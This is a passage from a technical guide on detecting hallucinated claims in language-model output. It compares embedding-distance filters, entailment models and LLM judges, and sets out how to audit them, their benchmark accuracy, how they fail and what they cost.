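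The audit should include some *true* claims that contain "not", such as "Apollo 11 did not lift off in 1968". If every negated claim in the audit is false, a program that rejects anything containing "not" will look excellent. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples in both directions. Inserting "not" into a true claim about FC Bayern Munich made it false, and adding "did not" to a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen made it true.

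The audit also needs claims without an anchor. These should include true claims that the store lacks, like the sentence about Grumman, and off-topic claims, both distant (yeast) and close (Apollo 12).

Someone other than the filter's builders should write at least some of the claims. It is better for two authors to work separately, so that the developer can adjust the filter on one author's claims and test it on the other's. A language model can draft the claims, but two people should label each one independently, without seeing its similarity score. The audit should also include a labelled sample of the live model's outputs, since deliberate errors can be much easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

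Ten anchors are too few. For a score that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC with $n$ good and $n$ bad claims is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}.$$

With 10 of each, the 95% margin is about ±0.26, so a useless encoder could easily score 0.70. With 50 the margin is ±0.11, and with 100 it is ±0.08. (The formula treats the claims as independent, although claims with the same anchor are not quite.)

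Every claim should go through the complete filter, with the full store and the live threshold. The developer then needs three sets of figures:

- the AUROC for similar wording and for different wording, calculated separately;
- the share of claims accepted in each of the four cells;
- the false acceptance rate for each kind of error.

The filter should be used to judge only topic if either AUROC on the second author's set is within the margin of 0.5. The same applies if the live threshold accepts more false claims in similar wording than the application can tolerate, or can reject them only by also rejecting most true claims in different wording. Given Frias's results, most filters will probably be limited to topic for this second reason. They can still detect off-topic claims well, and the claims about yeast and Apollo 12 test this directly.

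### Reading a claim against its facts

If distance can't establish support, a checker has to read the claim alongside the stored facts nearest to it. The checker can be an entailment model, which takes the facts as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. It can also be a model judge, which is a language model prompted to make the same assessment. The judge's prompt has to be about whether the facts support the claim, unlike Tarau's true-or-false prompt, which was about relevance to a topic.

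Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* and *Provenance LLM* both start by finding the nearest source text by embedding distance. *Provenance NLI* then uses an entailment model, while *Provenance LLM* asks a language model for a yes or no. In their documentation, both reject the sentence about Pluto from the company's distance-based check, again because the sources don't support it.

The defaults need attention here too. The entailment version retrieves only one chunk and accepts a claim at a confidence of 0.3. One chunk is enough in the documentation's example, because a chunk holds up to five sentences and the whole source has three. It would not be enough in a store with one fact per entry if a claim combined two facts, such as the dates of Apollo 11's launch and landing. In both versions, the default response to a failed check is "noop", which leaves the text unchanged.

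NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a similar check in the company's NeMo Guardrails library. The software prompts the judge to reply yes or no using only the evidence, converts the reply to a score, and withholds the answer if the score is below 0.5. It also blocks the answer if a reasoning model reaches its token limit before giving a verdict. That is the safe choice, but if the limit is low, many blocked answers could be mistaken for hallucinations.

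Embedding distance may be most useful in such a system for retrieving the nearest facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms (3.73 per error-free answer, up from 3.36). When they removed those sentences and kept the rest, false alarms nearly tripled.

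Retrieving the wrong source can be worse than retrieving none. A judge given no source raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer, while one given the source for a different answer raised 20.9. A simple precaution is to number the facts and require the judge to cite one for each error it reports. In the same study, this lowered false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and reduced recall by half a percentage point.

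Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a research system for checking text produced in several steps, also begins by having a language model select the relevant sentences by number. A program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent evidence. If the model selects nothing, VeriTrail labels the claim "Not Fully Supported", but it can search more widely before making that verdict final, in case the model missed something. A fact filter could do the same by retrieving 20 facts instead of 5 before it rejects a claim.

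### Relevance and grounding as separate scores

Some commercial services give each response two scores. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one for Amazon Bedrock, the company's platform for running AI models. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response answers the user's question. In the documentation's example, the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan:

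| Response | Grounded | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo. | yes | yes |
| The capital of Japan is London. | no | yes |
| The capital of UK is London. | yes | no |
| It is raining outside. | no | no |

A distance filter would reject the remark about rain and might well accept the other three. Unlike the relevance score, its topic check compares the response with the store, not with the question.

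In a bank example from the documentation, the source gives 23.99% as a credit card's charge for *late payments*. A response that calls 23.99% the card's *transaction* charge counts as relevant but ungrounded. Embedding distance would probably miss this error, because the number is right and nearly all the words come from the source.

Each score has its own threshold, and a response that falls below either one can be blocked. AWS suggests 0.7 for both as a starting point for conversational uses of its newer "Standard" tier. The older "Classic" tier lowers the grounding score even for reasonable inferences, so the same response can score differently on the two tiers. AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds if they switch. The service splits long responses into chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is, so irrelevant text can pass the relevance check.

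### How accurate the checkers are

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues) reported 75.7% for a 4-billion-parameter checker and listed an established 7-billion-parameter one at 77.4%. By mid-November 2026, the best published system was at 79.45%, and Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.51% for their own, which is effectively a tie.

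The average doesn't show how differently these systems behave. GauntletScore combines three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. Averaged over the datasets, it keeps 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, keeps 89.1% but catches only 66.6%. Results also vary by dataset, and the leading systems all score around 60% on ExpertQA, which has long answers to specialists' questions. Checking claims against a fact store may be easier, because some of the documents are much longer than a handful of stored facts.

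Even a good checker produces many false alarms when most claims are supported. On RAGTruth, the largest of the datasets, HalluGuard rejected 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims and 1,396 of 15,045 supported ones. Its false rejection rate was only 9%, but 41% of its rejections were correct. Switching off the reasoning it does before answering lowered its average on the full benchmark from 75.7% to 67.6%.

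Prices differ far more than accuracy. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. They work for a company that sells claim verification. Both models judged the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
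|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Jev, with its least confident verdicts passed to GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The differences in balanced accuracy are well within the margin of error, but Jev clearly accepts more unsupported claims than GPT-6 Astra. The combined system passes about 30% of claims to the expensive model. Passing a similar share chosen at random cost about the same, and the sample was too small to show that choosing by Jev's confidence worked any better.

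Small entailment models can run without a graphics processor. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) reports that a laptop scored about 58 claims a second by embedding similarity and 3.9 with an entailment model. On question answering in HaluEval, the entailment model had an AUROC of 0.795 and similarity had 0.736. But the similarity result came from treating *high* similarity to the source as a sign of a wrong answer, because HaluEval's plausible errors tend to overlap with the source more than right answers do. A filter that rejects distant answers uses the opposite rule, so its AUROC would have been 0.264.

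### How the checkers fail

Entailment models are sensitive to wording as well. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that its model's typical errors included taking a reported accusation as fact, treating an expected event as one that had happened, and giving high scores to malformed statements that merely shared words with the text. If a store says that planners *expected* a launch on a certain day, such a model might accept the claim that the launch took place. It helps to store only plain statements of what happened, or at least to test how the checker handles expectations and accusations.

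Paraphrase can also cause the opposite error, where a checker flags correct text. Kumar and colleagues combined many verdicts from an entailment model into a graph of claims and evidence. On answers that stayed close to their sources, the graph found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword their sources heavily, it flagged 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the good ones. When the same entailment model scored single pairs without the graph, the median support score was 0.986 for claims with errors and 0.995 for correct claims.

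Model judges may also answer from memory. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave judges 300 real-world claims with a fixed set of evidence. When the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages about other claims, the judges and a multi-step procedure built from the same models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of the substitute passages may have been relevant by chance, but memory is a likely cause too. A judge that knows who built Eagle could accept the Grumman claim even though the store doesn't mention the manufacturer. The audit should include true claims that the store lacks, especially well-known ones.

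A larger judge isn't necessarily better. In the same study, a model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 of the 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger model more often answered that there was not enough information, and it labelled only 44 of the 105 supported claims correctly, compared with 72 for the smaller one. If a filter accepted only claims judged to be supported, its false rejection rate would be 58% with the larger model and 31% with the smaller one. Prompting the smaller model five times with the evidence in different orders and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196, but used five times as many tokens.

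Model judges also miss many errors even when they have the right text. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini missed a third of the bad answers. GauntletScore includes a simple code rule for catching wrong dates and quantities, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule did no better overall than random rejection, as it rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, about 0.5% of each group. Numbers in a correct claim can differ from those in the source because of rounding or a change of units.

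The score from an entailment model or a judge needs its own threshold, which a developer can set with the conformal methods described earlier. The checker is also worth testing on the matched claims from the filter audit, because the entailment model in Frias's audit scored close to chance on the separately written test set.

### The cost of two stages

Suppose a model produces 10,000 claims and the distance filter rejects 3,000. The other 7,000 still need checking, because being close to a stored fact doesn't show that a claim is supported. The filter has saved 30% of the checking cost. At Do Rosario and Atef's prices, and at Faujdar and Kadvani's laptop speed for the entailment model, that comes to:

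| Checker | All 10,000 claims | The remaining 7,000 | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $89.30 | $62.51 | $26.79 |
| Jev and GPT-6 Astra combined | $29.20 | $20.44 | $8.76 |
| Jev | $0.48 | $0.34 | $0.14 |
| Entailment model on a laptop | 43 minutes | 30 minutes | 13 minutes |

The prices come from claims with much longer evidence than a few stored facts, so the actual prices would probably be lower. Embedding 10,000 claims takes about three minutes on the same laptop. This isn't extra work, because the system needs the embeddings anyway to retrieve facts for the checker.

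It is tempting to save the other 70% too and accept the 7,000 claims unchecked. Suppose the claims divide like this:

| | Rejected by distance | Passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 2,450 | 50 | 2,500 |
| On topic but unsupported | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Supported | 450 | 6,050 | 6,500 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 98% of off-topic claims but only 10% of claims that are on topic and unsupported. As a result, 950 of the 7,000 claims it passes (13.6%) have no support in the store. A checker with GauntletScore's average rates would catch about 733 of those 950, but it would also reject about 1,095 of the 6,050 supported claims. That would leave 5,172 claims, of which 217 (4.2%) are unsupported.

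### What early rejections lose

The 450 supported claims that the distance filter rejects never reach the checker. Many of them will be loosely worded or will state only part of a stored fact. A checker that accepts 82% of supported claims would have accepted about 370 of them, or somewhat fewer if loosely worded claims are also harder for it to verify. Rejecting claims early saves about seven cents for each of those 370 lost claims if the checker is GPT-6 Astra, but only 14 cents in total if it is Jev.

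At that price, saving money is little reason to reject claims early. The distance filter can still retrieve the facts, and it can reject clearly off-topic claims if its threshold is loose enough to let nearly all supported claims through. Early rejection makes more sense when the checker is expensive or slow, or when most of the output is off topic.

An early rejection also gives less information than a checker's verdict. An entailment model can classify the claim about Grumman as neither supported nor contradicted by the facts, so an editor learns that the store may have a gap. The distance filter produces only a low similarity score, which the claim about yeast also receives.

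Wrong rejections can do more harm in systems that respond to a failed check by prompting the model to try again, because the model may change something that was right. Kumar and colleagues measured this with a judge that saw a response but not the instructions behind it. The responses met 84% of their requirements before the judge's feedback and 70% after one round of revision. When the researchers told the model to revise without any feedback, the figure rose to 87%. A distance filter's rejection doesn't identify an error either, so it is safer to drop the claim or send it to a checker than to have the model revise it.

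The developer can estimate the loss by sending a random sample of early rejections to the checker and having a person review the ones it accepts. In the example, 15% of the rejected claims are supported, so a sample of 200 would contain about 30 supported claims, enough to show that the threshold is too strict. If a person read all 200 and found no supported claims, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, or 45 of the 3,000.
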